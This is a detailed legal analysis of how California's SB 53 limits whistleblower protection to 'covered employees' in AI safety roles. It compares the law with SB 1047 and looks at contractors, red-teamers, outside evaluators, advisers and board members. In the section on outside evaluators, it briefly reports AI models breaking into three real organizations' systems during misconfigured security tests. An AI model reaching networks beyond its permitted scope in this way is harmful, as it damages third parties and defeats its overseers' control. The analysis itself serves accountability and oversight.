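SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. A company can therefore release a model despite alarming test results if its framework allows this and it describes the results honestly. It can also miss a danger because its framework includes no test for it.

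An engineer outside the covered class can lose her job for warning about either situation, whether she writes to the Attorney General or to her manager.

An engineer outside a safety role could tell a colleague on a safety team what she has seen. If that colleague is a covered employee, SB 53 protects him when he reports the danger to the Attorney General, but the company could still punish the engineer for raising it.

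### One engineer, four cases

The engineer in these cases works on pretraining in San Francisco and has no safety duties. During a training run, she sees signs that the new model can tell a trained virologist how to make a dangerous virus spread more easily. She writes to the Attorney General, and the company fires her for it. In each case, the company also fires a dangerous-capability tester, a covered employee, who saw the same signs and sent the same letter.

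| Case | Pretraining engineer | Covered employee |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The company skips a test its framework promises | Protected | Protected |
| (b) The framework never addressed the danger | Not protected, unless the company made false or misleading statements about it | Protected |
| (c) The company's revenue is below $500 million, so it has no framework duty | Not protected, with the same exception | Protected |
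| (d) The engineer is reasonably mistaken about the law | Protected | Protected |

Suppose a company's framework promises to test a model for a particular ability before release, and the company releases the model without running the test. That violates SB 53, and Labor Code section 1102.5 protects an engineer who reports it. But it is hard for her to know that the company skipped the test. Another team runs the tests and wouldn't have sent her the results, so not having seen any is weak evidence. A message in which a manager cancels the test would be enough.

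The company might answer that it had changed the framework before the release but had not yet published the change, which it has 30 days to do. An engineer who relied on the published version would still have had reasonable cause to believe that the company broke its promise.

The tester can report the same violation under SB 53 or section 1102.5. She can also report the danger itself, so her protection does not depend on what the developer promised in its framework.

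(b) The model poses a danger that nobody tested for. The framework measures only whether a model helps novices. The company runs that test and releases the model after it passes, so nothing the engineer has seen is a violation.

The engineer's lawyer would look for a violation of the law that she could report. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must cover, including cybersecurity, incident response and the risks of using models internally. Leaving one out would break the law, and she could report that. But her company's framework does address dangerous capabilities. It measures them badly, which is probably lawful. If the company has also avoided making misleading claims about the model, it can probably fire her legally for the letter.

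The tester can report the danger itself under SB 53. The statute lists expert-level help in making a biological weapon, so she only needs to explain why more than 50 deaths or serious injuries are foreseeable.

**(c) The smaller company.** The developer has trained a model above the computing threshold, but it and its affiliates together had less than $500 million in revenue last year. It does not need a framework, and its report on the new model only has to cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It can release the model without testing it, so the engineer has no violation to report.

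The company's public statements can change this. If it says on its website that it tests every model for biological risks, and it did not test this one, the engineer can report a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The exact wording matters because "We test every model" is false if the company skipped one, while "We intend to test future models" may have been true when the company wrote it.

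SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law without facing a fine. The tester still has the same protection as in case (b), because Section 1102.5 requires a violation of a statute, whether or not the statute carries a penalty.

**(d) The reasonable mistake.** The engineer reads the framework as requiring the virus test before anyone uses the model inside the company. The company uses the model internally without running the test first, so she reports a violation. A court later decides that the framework required the test only before public release and that the company broke no law.

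Section 1102.5 still protects an engineer who is reasonably mistaken about whether her employer broke the law, under a December 2025 California Court of Appeal decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*. Manuel Contreras, a sanitation worker at a produce company, accused his employer of breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The company fired him. The act forbids unequal pay on grounds of sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras testified that he did not think any of these was the reason. A jury awarded him more than $182,000, but the trial judge overturned the verdict on the whistleblower claim. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, holding that an employee's belief that the employer broke the law must be reasonable but need not be legally correct (Ettinger 2025, *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code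 section 1102.5(b)*).

Lewitt Hackman's *Wage Complaints in California*, however, quotes the court's warning that a worker may not rely on a violation of a law that does not exist. The jury decides whether a belief was reasonable, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. National Law Review's account of the ruling mentions that Contreras had a tenth-grade education, and a jury might expect a senior engineer to read the rules more closely.

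In February 2026 OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, believed OpenAI's framework required (*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and disputed the group's reading, Nolan reported. An OpenAI engineer who had made the same complaint to the Attorney General could have pointed to the company's own report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, which describes the launch as "activating the associated safeguards". Section 1102.5 would probably have protected her even if OpenAI's reading was right.

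*Contreras* may also reach into case (b), with an odd result. SB 53 does not forbid the release of a dangerous model, but an engineer could reasonably suppose that a law widely described as an AI safety law did. She would be wrong about what a real statute prohibits, as Contreras was, and section 1102.5 might protect her letter. A colleague who had read SB 53 carefully, knew that the release was lawful and sent the same letter would have no protection. (An engineer who believed that the vetoed SB 1047 was in force would be relying on a law that does not exist.)

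An engineer who wrongly believes an activity is illegal is safer reporting it than refusing to take part. Section 1102.5 protects workers who refuse to take part in an activity that "would result in" a violation, but unlike its protection for reports, its protection for refusals has no wording about reasonable cause. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), the Court of Appeal required a worker who relied on the refusal protection to show that the activity would actually have broken the law.

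For the tester, the mistake hardly matters, because she can rely on the danger whatever the framework required.

### Rights reserved to covered employees

SB 53 requires a developer to notify covered employees of their rights. Greenberg Traurig advises employers to give clear notice "to all employees", which would be sensible, but the statute doesn't require it. Other employees get the general whistleblower notice that section 1102.8 requires every California employer to display, which includes the hotline's number. An engineer can learn from this notice that she may report violations, but because it was written for every industry, she may not learn that breaking a promise in a safety framework is now a violation.

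Only covered employees have a right to use the anonymous internal channel at large developers and to receive its monthly updates. Another engineer who reports a violation through the channel is probably still protected, because section 1102.5 protects reports to people with authority to investigate, and the people who run the channel have that authority. Companies would do well to open it to everyone, because the Institute warns that a company can more easily work out who made an anonymous report if only a small group could have made it.

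Of the rights that SB 53 reserves for covered employees, the ban on restrictive contracts matters most. Section 1102.5 forbids a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations but does not mention contracts. SB 53 does, and its ban also covers contracts that would stop a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5. A developer might therefore argue that it can use contracts to stop everyone else from making such reports.

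A company's argument that a confidentiality agreement bars an engineer from reporting violations should fail. Under section 3513 of the Civil Code, a private agreement cannot override a law established for a public reason, and firing an engineer for a protected report is retaliation whatever she signed. The company has a much better case when she reports a danger that breaks no law. A confidentiality agreement that covers test results may well bind her, and she could face a lawsuit as well as dismissal if she sends them to the Attorney General.

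SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests. The exemption does not mention other employees' reports, but an older exemption for complaints to the Attorney General probably covers them. The Attorney General's yearly statistics also need not include an engineer's report of a framework violation under section 1102.5, so they may be of little use in judging how well the general law serves AI engineers.

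### Other laws that might fill the gap

In their letter opposing the bill, the trade groups relied on section 6310 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who complain of unsafe working conditions or practices. Unlike section 1102.5, it does not require a violation of law. An engineer who fears that a model controlling laboratory equipment will injure the people in the room can complain to her employer or to the state's workplace safety agency and rely on this section. But the danger has to lie in her job or workplace. A model that could help a stranger make a virus is a danger to the public, and a court would be very unlikely to treat it as a working condition.

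The letter also wrongly claimed that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". That act protects people who report fraud and breaches of securities rules at public companies.

Federal law on government contractors has similar wording that could help some AI engineers. Section 4701 of title 10 of the United States Code protects employees of defense contractors, not only safety staff, who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to certain recipients, including inspectors general, members of Congress and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. OpenAI and xAI both won Defense Department agreements in 2025, so the section may protect an engineer at either company who reports a danger that breaks no law, where California law would not. It is unclear whether the danger must be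 connected to the defense work, and whether every kind of agreement with the department counts. An engineer would want legal advice on both points before reporting.

California also lets workers sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. This is known as a *Tameny* claim, after a 1980 case about an employee who refused to take part in price-fixing, and workers can win punitive damages. The policy must be fundamental and based on a constitution, a statute or a regulation that implements a statute. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), an inspector lost his job after he objected to his employer shipping defective aircraft parts. The state Supreme Court let his claim proceed because federal aircraft safety regulations supplied the policy.

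An AI engineer who wants to report a danger that breaks no law has no comparable regulation to rely on. She could argue that SB 53 expresses a fundamental policy in favor of warnings about catastrophic risk. The company would reply that the Legislature chose to protect only some of the employees who give such warnings. The closest precedent favors the company. In *Jennings v. Marralle* (1994), a worker at a business with fewer than five employees sued over age discrimination. The state's discrimination law exempted businesses that small, and the California Supreme Court held that she could not use a public policy claim to get around the exemption. A court would probably treat SB 53's limit to covered employees the same way.

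## How SB 1047 drew the line and how SB 53 moved it

SB 1047 would have protected any employee of a developer, including a pretraining engineer, from being fired for warning the Attorney General about a lawful but dangerous release. SB 53 offered the same protection until September 2025, when its drafters limited it to covered employees. The limiting phrase, "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk, was already in SB 1047, but there it restricted only outsiders such as contractors and unpaid advisers.

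### The definition in SB 1047

The Legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Its whistleblower rules were in a proposed section 22607 of the Business and Professions Code. The version that went to the governor is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Subdivision (g) of section 22607 borrows the Labor Code's definition of "employee" in section 1132.4 and adds two further groups:

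- "contractors or subcontractors and unpaid advisors" who are "involved with assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical harm" from the models that the bill covered;
- corporate officers.

(*Critical harm* was SB 1047's term for disasters such as mass casualties from a weapon that a model helped to create.)

Section 1132.4, part of an old law on professional strikebreakers, defines an employee as someone who works for wages or salary under a contract of employment, whatever the kind of work. The condition about risk appears only in the paragraph on contractors and advisers, so it can't restrict the ordinary employees section 1132.4 already covers. A separate paragraph covers corporate officers without any condition.

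A recruiter at a developer would therefore have qualified as easily as a dangerous-capability tester. But she would rarely have had anything to report, because SB 1047 also required "reasonable cause to believe", and recruiters, unlike pretraining engineers, seldom see test results.

It is less clear whether the condition applied to contractors or only to unpaid advisers. California courts usually apply a qualifying phrase only to the words just before it, which here are "unpaid advisors". They make an exception when the phrase fits everything in the series equally well, as this one does. Contractors therefore probably also had to be involved with the risk, which would exclude, for example, a firm hired to repaint the offices.

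SB 1047 took its definition of "contractor or subcontractor" from section 1777.1 of the Labor Code, which concerns public works and describes firms and their responsible managers. A freelance researcher who tested models from home might have had to argue that she counted as a firm.

SB 1047 more clearly protected people employed by a contractor. It forbade retaliation by a developer's contractors and subcontractors as well as by the developer, so a testing firm could not have punished its own tester for a protected report. Developers would also have had to open their anonymous internal channels to contractors' staff who worked on covered models, with the same protection against retaliation as the developers' own employees. This right did not depend on working on risk, so a subcontractor's employee who rated a chatbot's answers could have used the channel.

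SB 1047 gave employees less protection for internal reports than SB 53 now gives covered employees. Its main ban on retaliation covered reports to the Attorney General and the Labor Commissioner but did not mention reports to a manager. An employee who raised a danger inside the company would have had to rely on the rules for the internal channel, which implied protection from retaliation but did not spell it out.

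### SB 53 from March to July 2025

The first versions of SB 53 also protected employees regardless of their jobs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2025) analysis of the 27 March 2025 text describes a ban on retaliating against "an employee" and a duty to notify "all employees" of their rights. The committee wrote about protecting people with direct knowledge of the risks and did not single out safety teams. Its summary of the bill does not define "employee", so it does not show whether contractors were protected at that stage.

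By July the bill had its own definition of an employee. For a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the bill with the amendments its author had accepted. An employee was "a person who performs services for an employer", including corporate officers and any "contractor, subcontractor, or an unpaid advisor involved with assessing, managing, or addressing catastrophic risk". The contractor group could include independent contractors, freelancers, people employed by a labor contractor (a business that supplies workers for a client's ordinary work) and board members.

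The drafters had kept SB 1047's structure, which protected the company's own staff unconditionally and outsiders only if they met a condition, but had fixed some of its problems. Freelancers no longer had to meet the definition of a public works contractor to qualify. Board members, whom SB 1047 did not name, now qualified if they were involved with catastrophic risk.

The opening words created a new difficulty because, read alone, they would have covered every contractor, even a freelance translator, who also "performs services for an employer". But the condition about risk would then have had no effect, so a court would probably have excluded the translator.

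A separate clause in the July text also barred developers from using a rule, policy or contract to stop certain suppliers and their employees from reporting a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the transparency rules, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. The clause covered firms that supplied a developer with goods or services "related to the assessment, management, or addressing of catastrophic risk".

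This clause addressed a gap in the definition of "employee". A laboratory that tests models under its own name doesn't obviously supply labor for the developer's ordinary work, so its staff might not have counted as people employed by a labor contractor.

The clause was weaker than the protection for employees. It barred the developer from silencing a testing firm but did not mention retaliation, which the rule for employees did. A developer could not have enforced a confidentiality agreement against a firm that went to the Attorney General, but the clause did not stop the developer from giving the next contract to one of the firm's competitors. The clause also did not bind the testing firm, which might have had its own reasons to punish an employee who upset a client.

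### The September text

The version of 5 September 2025 replaced "employee" with "covered employee", a term that left out contractors, advisers and board members. The condition that had applied to those outsiders now applied to the company's own staff. The enacted law also has no clause on service providers.

The drafters also made the phrase stricter when they moved it. In July a contractor had to be "involved with" the risk, while a covered employee must be "responsible for" assessing, managing or addressing it. An engineer who sets up the machines on which colleagues run virus tests is involved with assessing a risk but may not be responsible for assessing it.

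The other change made the condition easier to meet. The July text referred to catastrophic risk, while the September text refers to the risk of critical safety incidents, some of which require injury to only one person. The engineer who designs the emergency stop for laboratory equipment is a covered employee under the enacted law, but she might have failed the July test if she had been a contractor.

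The limit on employees looks deliberate. The July version of the bill stated that its whistleblower section "does not impair or limit the applicability of Section 1102.5". The enacted version of that sentence adds a reference to "employees who are not covered employees", so whoever rewrote it knew the new definition would leave some employees out.

Other employees also lost a protection against restrictive contracts. The July text barred a developer from entering into a contract that would prevent "an employee" from making a report protected by section 1102.5. The enacted rule protects only covered employees, which leaves open whether a confidentiality agreement can stop an ordinary engineer from making such a report.

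In one respect the September version protected more people than the July amendments, which applied the whistleblower rules only to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The ban on retaliation now has no revenue threshold, so it protects a tester at a company that has trained a very large model but takes in $60 million a year.

### The versions compared

The table shows whether each class of worker is protected when reporting to the Attorney General a danger that breaks no law. It assumes the employer is large enough for the bill to apply. "Works on the risk" is shorthand for whatever wording each version of the text used. The March column follows the Senate committee's summary.

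| Worker | SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | SB 53, 27 March 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53, 5 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee who works on the risk | Protected | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Any other employee | Protected | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Corporate officer | Protected | Not specified | Protected | Only if a covered employee |
| Contractor who works on the risk | Protected | Not specified | Protected | Not protected |
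| Any other contractor | Probably not protected | Not specified | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Unpaid adviser who works on the risk | Protected | Not specified | Protected | Not protected |
| Board member who works on the risk | Not named | Not specified | Protected | Not protected |
| Employee of an outside firm that assesses the risk | Protected against the firm | Not specified | The developer could not silence her by contract | Not protected |

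The change in the second row matters most for most of a developer's workforce. The official account of the September amendments left it out.

### What the Assembly committee recorded

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill again on 11 September, less than a week after the new text appeared. According to the committee's analysis, the bill had "been narrowed in several significant ways" to address opposition concerns. The analysis listed 13 changes, including "Removal of contractors from whistleblower protections", but did not list the restriction of those protections to employees in certain jobs.

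The committee introduced the list with the word "including", so it was not meant to be complete. One item, "narrowing and refining various definitions", is broad enough to cover the new definition of a protected employee, although the committee's example concerned dangerous capabilities. Further on, the committee's summary of the bill's provisions gave the full definition of "covered employee", but a legislator would have had to compare it with the July text to learn that it had changed.

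The opening summaries of the two analyses would not have helped. In July the committee wrote that the bill protected "employees and contractors of large developers", and in September that it protected "employees of frontier model developers who report certain risks or noncompliance". A reader comparing the two would have concluded that only contractors had lost protection.

The committee's comments on the whistleblower section also do not mention the added word "covered". They explain that recent amendments "removed contractors from the definition of 'covered employees'", which leaves testers and auditors from outside the company unprotected. The July text protected employees and did not use the term "covered employee".

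The privacy committee said little because the merits of the whistleblower section were the responsibility of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, which it said had "thoroughly analyzed this part of the bill". But the Judiciary Committee had approved SB 53 by 12 votes to 0 before the July hearing, when the bill still protected every employee. The Senate's 37–0 vote also came before the September amendments. Unless the Judiciary Committee took the bill up again in September, neither Assembly committee appears to have examined how the new limit affects engineers outside safety roles. Both houses later passed the final text, which included the definition.

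This history could matter in court if a judge finds the definition ambiguous. A worker near the boundary could argue that legislators would have expected the list of concessions they had just read to mention the loss of protection for most of a company's engineers, so "covered employee" must be a broad class, close to the one it replaced. The company would answer that an incomplete list is weak evidence of what the Legislature intended, and that the statute itself mentions employees who are not covered. The company has the better argument on whether the class is limited at all. The omission may help the worker a little on where the limit falls, but judges seldom give much weight to what a committee left out.

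### What employees could report under each text

SB 1047 protected a broad class of workers and also let them report a broad range of problems. Employees could report a breach of the developer's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk that an AI model would cause or materially enable critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model did not have to be one that the bill otherwise regulated. Critical harm meant mass casualties (the bill gave no number), at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of incident, or other grave harms of comparable severity. SB 53's March text also protected a broad class, but employees could report only a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, or a false or misleading statement about how the developer managed such a risk. The July amendments lowered the casualty figure to 50 and let employees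 report any violation of the transparency rules. The September text kept both changes, but it required the danger to be "specific and substantial" and dropped July's reference to harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", so only harm from a single incident counts. SB 1047 would also have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Many dangerous releases would therefore have been violations, which any employee could have reported under section 1102.5 even without SB 1047's own whistleblower rules. SB 53 has no such prohibition, so an engineer who learns of a dangerous release depends much more on the right to report a danger, and the September text took that right away from her.

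## Contractors, outside evaluators, advisers and board members

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the September 2025 amendments to SB 53 left outside contractors, auditors and red-teamers unprotected. Red-teamers deliberately attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Under SB 53, someone who works on a frontier model but isn't the developer's employee has about the same rights as any member of the public. She can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the developer can stop working with her for doing so.

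A company can't decide on its own who counts as an employee. Many people who sign contracts as "independent contractors" are employees under California law, and a full-time red-teamer may well be one of them.

### How much developers rely on outsiders

No frontier developer appears to publish the number of contractors who work on its models. The San Francisco Public Press wrote in December 2025 that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, but gave no figure. The best-known count, reported by The New York Times in May 2019, covers all of Google, which had about 121,000 temporary and contract workers that March and 102,000 employees. Many of those workers had nothing to do with AI, so the count is weak evidence of who tests models today.

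The Institute for Law & AI wrote in early 2026 that frontier companies often use contractors for red-teaming and safety evaluations, and commonly hire them for long engagements and even for management, but it gave no numbers.

The reports that SB 53 requires on new models will not provide better figures. According to the Assembly committee's summary, the bill as it stood on 8 July 2025 would also have made developers publish when outside evaluators had access and how much, whether they were independent, and how far the developer restricted what they could tell the public or government officials. Under the enacted text, a reader may learn that an outside firm tested a model but not whether that firm is free to discuss its findings.

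Outsiders can learn of serious problems before the developer's own staff do. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Outside firms ran tests of this kind, so one of their employees could have been the first to notice a model reaching a real network. If such a break-in injures nobody, the developer probably does not have to report it to the state. A tester who wanted to warn the Attorney General would then be reporting a danger, not a violation. If the danger was large enough, SB 53 would protect a tester employed by the developer who sent that warning, but not one employed by an outside firm.

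### Who could retaliate, and how

The table assumes that each person works in California and reports to the Attorney General.

| Worker | Employer | What the developer could do | Protected for reporting a violation? | Protected for reporting a danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual contractor | None, if she is truly independent | End the contract, withdraw model access, sue over a confidentiality agreement | No | No |
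| Staffing agency worker | The agency, and perhaps the developer too | End the assignment | Yes against the agency, and against the developer if it is a joint employer | Only if the developer is a joint employer and her role is covered |
| Employee of an outside evaluation firm | The firm | Drop the firm, withdraw its access, ask the firm to take her off the project | Yes, but only against the firm | No |
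| Unpaid adviser | None | End the role, sue over a confidentiality agreement | No | No |
| Board member | None, unless she also has a job at the company | Decline to renominate her, sue for breach of her duties | No | No |

A truly independent contractor has very little recourse when she loses her work. She can't bring a *Tameny* claim, the lawsuit for dismissals that violate public policy, because the Court of Appeal held in *Sistare-Meyer v. YMCA* (1997) that only employees can. Testing firms can't bring one either, because the same court refused in *Harris v. Atlantic Richfield* (1993) to extend the claim to terminated commercial contracts. So a developer may decline to renew a red-teamer's contract because she wrote to the Attorney General, and may tell her so.

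### The ABC test

The contractor's best hope is to show that she was an employee all along. California uses the *ABC test*, which the state Supreme Court adopted in *Dynamex* (2018) and the Legislature then wrote into the Labor Code. Under the text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 2775*, anyone who provides "labor or services for remuneration" is an employee unless the company that hired her proves three things:

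- (A) she is free from the company's control and direction, both under the contract and in fact;
- (B) her work is outside the usual course of the company's business;
- (C) she customarily runs an independent business of the same kind.

If the company fails to prove any one of them, she is an employee.

The test applies "for purposes of this code", meaning the Labor Code, which contains SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions on AB 5* notes an exception for provisions where the Legislature has defined the employment relationship differently. A developer could argue that "covered employee" is such a definition. The argument is weak because section 1107(b) limits coverage to employees with certain duties and does not define "employee".

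Legislators deliberately removed contractors from the bill, and the developer could also point this out. But the removal doesn't exclude workers who are employees under the ABC test.

Suppose a red-teamer has worked 40 hours a week for one developer for two years. Her contract calls her an independent contractor, and she invoices monthly. She tests whether new models can help someone make a biological weapon, and she sits with salaried testers who do the same work. According to the agency, neither her contract's label nor the tax form she receives decides her status.

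The developer's best chance is on part A, since a red-teamer may choose her own methods and hours. But a company can fail this part without controlling every detail of the work, if it keeps the kind of control a business usually has over its employees. The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *ABC Test* gives two examples that the court in *Dynamex* took from Vermont. Knitters who worked at home from a company's patterns were under its control, even if they chose their own hours. A specialist in historic reconstruction was not, since he set his own schedule, worked unsupervised, bought his own materials and had turned down a job with the company. A red-teamer who works through a list of dangers assigned by the developer's team lead is closer to the knitters.

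The developer will probably lose on part B, because this red-teamer does the same work as the salaried testers beside her. Workers whose role is comparable to that of existing employees will usually fall within the usual course of the hiring company's business. A cake decorator whom a bakery hires regularly does, for example, but a plumber who fixes a leak in a shop does not. A large developer will also struggle to argue that assessing catastrophic risks is not part of its business, since its published framework must cover those assessments. It could reply that the framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties for them, so SB 53 itself treats some testing as outsiders' work. That reply is reasonable when the tester is an independent laboratory, but not when she works in the developer's office.

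She should easily win on part C. The developer would have to prove that she already runs an independent business. The usual signs are incorporation, advertising and services offered to other customers, but she has had one client for two years.

So she is very likely an employee. The Institute for Law & AI says only that full-time contractors on long contracts "could" make this argument in court. That seems too cautious for a case as strong as hers, but fair for the typical tester, who works part-time or for several clients.

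### Exemptions that could defeat the claim

A developer that loses under the ABC test can try to show that the test doesn't apply. Under most exemptions, courts instead apply the *Borello* test, named after a 1989 case. They weigh many factors together, such as who controls the work, who supplies the tools, how long the work lasts and whether the developer can end it at will. The developer still has to prove that the worker is independent.

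The business-to-business exemption is the most obvious one to try. The worker must be a sole proprietor or have formed a business entity, and must have a written contract. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) lists 12 further criteria, and the ABC test applies if even one is not met. For example, the worker must advertise her services, have a business location separate from the developer's, and be able to negotiate her own rates and serve other clients without restriction. She must also supply her own tools, except for proprietary materials she needs for the job, which would surely include an unreleased model.

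The two-year red-teamer doesn't meet these criteria. A biosecurity consultant with her own company and six clients may well meet them, unless the developer has forbidden her to work for its rivals. That restriction would protect the developer's secrets, but the developer could lose the exemption because of it.

The exemption for "data aggregators" in section 2782 of the Labor Code is less familiar but may cause more trouble for testers. A data aggregator is an organization that gathers feedback on things like products and services from willing individuals. An AI developer that pays people to try its model and report problems could plausibly claim to be one. The exemption requires that the person be free from direction over the content of her feedback, use independent judgment, earn at least the equivalent of the minimum wage, and be able to refuse requests without penalty. Someone who picks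 up red-teaming tasks on a website when she wants to might meet these conditions, but a red-teamer who has to cover the topics on her team lead's list does not.

Two other exemptions probably don't apply, though they sound as if they would. One covers only engineers with a state license, which software engineers seldom hold. Another covers advisers to a "journal, book, periodical, evaluation, other publication" or educational work. A developer might argue that "evaluation" includes safety evaluations, but the words around it are all about publishing.

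Even if an exemption applies, the two-year red-teamer would have a good case for being an employee under *Borello*. She uses the developer's systems, does work that is a regular part of its business and has stayed for two years. Her special skill counts somewhat against her. Her freedom to choose her own methods counts against her less than it might seem, because courts have found workers to be employees even without detailed control when the company controls the operation as a whole and the work doesn't require closer control.

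In *Bennett v. Rancho California Water District* (2019), the Court of Appeal allowed an information technology consultant labeled as a contractor to pursue a whistleblower claim under section 1102.5 as an employee. The court decided the case before the ABC test applied to such claims.

### Why employee status is not enough

If a contractor proves that she was an employee, section 1102.5 protects her when she reports violations. She is protected for reporting a danger only if she also had the duties of a covered employee.

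The red-teamer who tests for biological weapons meets that condition, but someone with an identical contract who checks whether a chatbot insults its users does not. Neither does a worker who rates the quality of answers. Both would be in the same position as the pretraining engineer.

A contractor may find it easier than an employee to prove what she was responsible for, because contracts with outside workers usually list their tasks. A line such as "assess whether the model assists with pathogen design" is excellent evidence. But the developer will not have sent her SB 53's notice of rights, since it did not consider her an employee.

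Her larger problem is that she has to decide whether to send the letter before any court has decided her status. If the developer ends her contract and she sues, the parties will first dispute whether she was an employee, then whether she was a covered one, and only then why the developer ended the contract. A salaried tester's lawsuit usually starts with the third question. A developer with a large legal budget has good reason to contest the first two.

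### Workers supplied by a staffing agency

A tester hired through a staffing agency is normally an employee of the agency, which pays her wages and issues her W-2. Section 1102.5 therefore protects her against the agency if she reports that the developer broke the law, since the violation need not be her own employer's. But she may lose work even if the agency has nothing against her, because the developer can ask for somebody else and the agency may have no other work to offer her.

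She would need to show that the developer is also her employer. California law recognizes *joint employment*, in which two companies employ the same worker. The ABC test probably would not help her prove it. In *Curry v. Equilon Enterprises* (2018), a case about the manager of a Shell station, the Court of Appeal held that the test distinguishes employees from contractors and does not determine whether a second company is also an employer. A court would look mainly at how much control the developer has over her work.

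In *Jimenez v. U.S. Continental Marketing* (2019), a woman who had worked at a company for years through a temporary agency sued it for discrimination and retaliation under the state's discrimination law. The jury found that the company was not her employer, but the Court of Appeal disagreed because the company directed her day-to-day work, even though the agency handled her pay. An agency tester who takes assignments from an AI developer's team lead and uses the developer's internal systems could realistically make the same argument. The case did not involve section 1102.5 or SB 53, so a court could still choose a stricter test.

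Seyfarth's *Litigating California Wage & Hour Class and PAGA Actions* explains that the business-to-business exemption covers only the business entity, not the people who work for it. The developer therefore can't rely on the exemption by arguing that the agency is a business and she is part of a deal between businesses.

Section 2810.3 of the Labor Code makes many companies share responsibility, without any need to prove joint employment, for the unpaid wages and workers' compensation insurance of workers supplied by a labor contractor. It does not cover retaliation for reporting a dangerous model.

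### Employees of outside evaluation firms

An evaluation firm tests models under its own name, usually for several developers, and manages its own staff. A developer is therefore much less likely to be a joint employer of the firm's testers than of agency workers.

If such a tester learns that a developer released a model without a test it had promised in its framework, and she tells the Attorney General, Section 1102.5 forbids her firm to punish her for the report. This holds even if the developer demands her removal, because the firm's wish to keep its client is not a reason independent of her report. If she instead reports a danger that breaks no law, the firm may fire her, since SB 53's ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers.

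The developer can retaliate more simply by ending the firm's access to its models. The firm can't do its work without access, and no law requires the developer to grant it. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making reports or taking part in a government investigation. A firm's managers can foresee losing access, so they have a motive to discourage reports before a developer complains.

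To win a suit against the developer for interfering with her at-will job, a tester must show that the developer did something independently unlawful (*Reeves v. Hanlon*, 2004). Pressing a contractor to replace her usually isn't unlawful on its own.

The wording of SB 53 gives a tester employed by an outside evaluation firm another argument that she is protected. Section 1107(b) refers to "an employee responsible for assessing" the risk without specifying whose employee, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws. Section 1107.1 likewise bars a frontier developer from retaliating against "a covered employee", without the word "its". The tester is an employee, and her job is to assess the risk. Read literally, the law would forbid the developer to punish her or to sign a contract with her firm that stops her from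 reporting to the Attorney General.

A court would probably reject this reading. Other parts of section 1107.1 assume that the developer is the employer, for example by preserving its power to dismiss a covered employee for unrelated conduct. The July 2025 bill had a separate clause to stop developers from silencing service providers and their employees. That clause would have been largely unnecessary if "employee" already included them, and the drafters removed it. The Assembly committee's statement about red-teamers and auditors also weighs against this reading. A tester who has already lost her position risks little by making the argument, but it would be unsafe to rely on it when deciding whether to send a report.

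### The 2026 law on AI auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed AB 1405, which concerns AI auditors. It does not appear to have changed SB 53's definition of a covered employee, so SB 53 still does not protect an auditor's staff when they warn of a danger in a developer's model.

AB 1405 may help them in a narrower way. Its rules are state law, so section 1102.5 protects an employee from retaliation by her auditing firm if she reports that the firm broke those rules. This would be true even if AB 1405 had no whistleblower provision.

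SB 53 does not require developers to undergo independent audits. Until September 2025 the bill would have required them from 2030, but the drafters dropped that requirement along with the protection for contractors. A developer that voluntarily hires an auditor can replace it the next year.

### Advisers and board members

The ABC test covers people who work for remuneration, so an unpaid adviser can't use it. In *Mendoza v. Town of Ross* (2005), a discrimination case, the Court of Appeal held that an unpaid community service officer was not an employee. An adviser who receives shares or a monthly stipend has a better claim, because remuneration doesn't have to be called a salary. But she would also need a covered role, and someone who attends four meetings a year and offers opinions is hard to describe as "responsible for" assessing a risk.

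A large developer's directors may know more than any other outsider, because each quarter they see what covered employees have reported through the anonymous channel and how the company responded. A director accused in a report does not see that report. A director could learn from the quarterly updates that three testers had warned about the same model and that management had done nothing. If she told the Attorney General, SB 53 would not protect her, although it would protect each of the testers.

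A company can't fire a director as it would an employee, but its shareholders can usually vote her out without giving a reason, and a founder who controls most of the votes can do so alone. Directors also owe the company a duty of confidentiality, so a report could lead to a lawsuit. A director who also works for the company, such as a chief scientist with a seat on the board, can be a covered employee because of her job. SB 53 would then protect her job but probably not her board seat.

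### What an outsider can still do

SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to run a system that any member of the public can use to report a critical safety incident. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The office must review reports from developers but does not have to review those from the public. The system only covers incidents, so a tester cannot use it to report a concern about something that has not happened yet.

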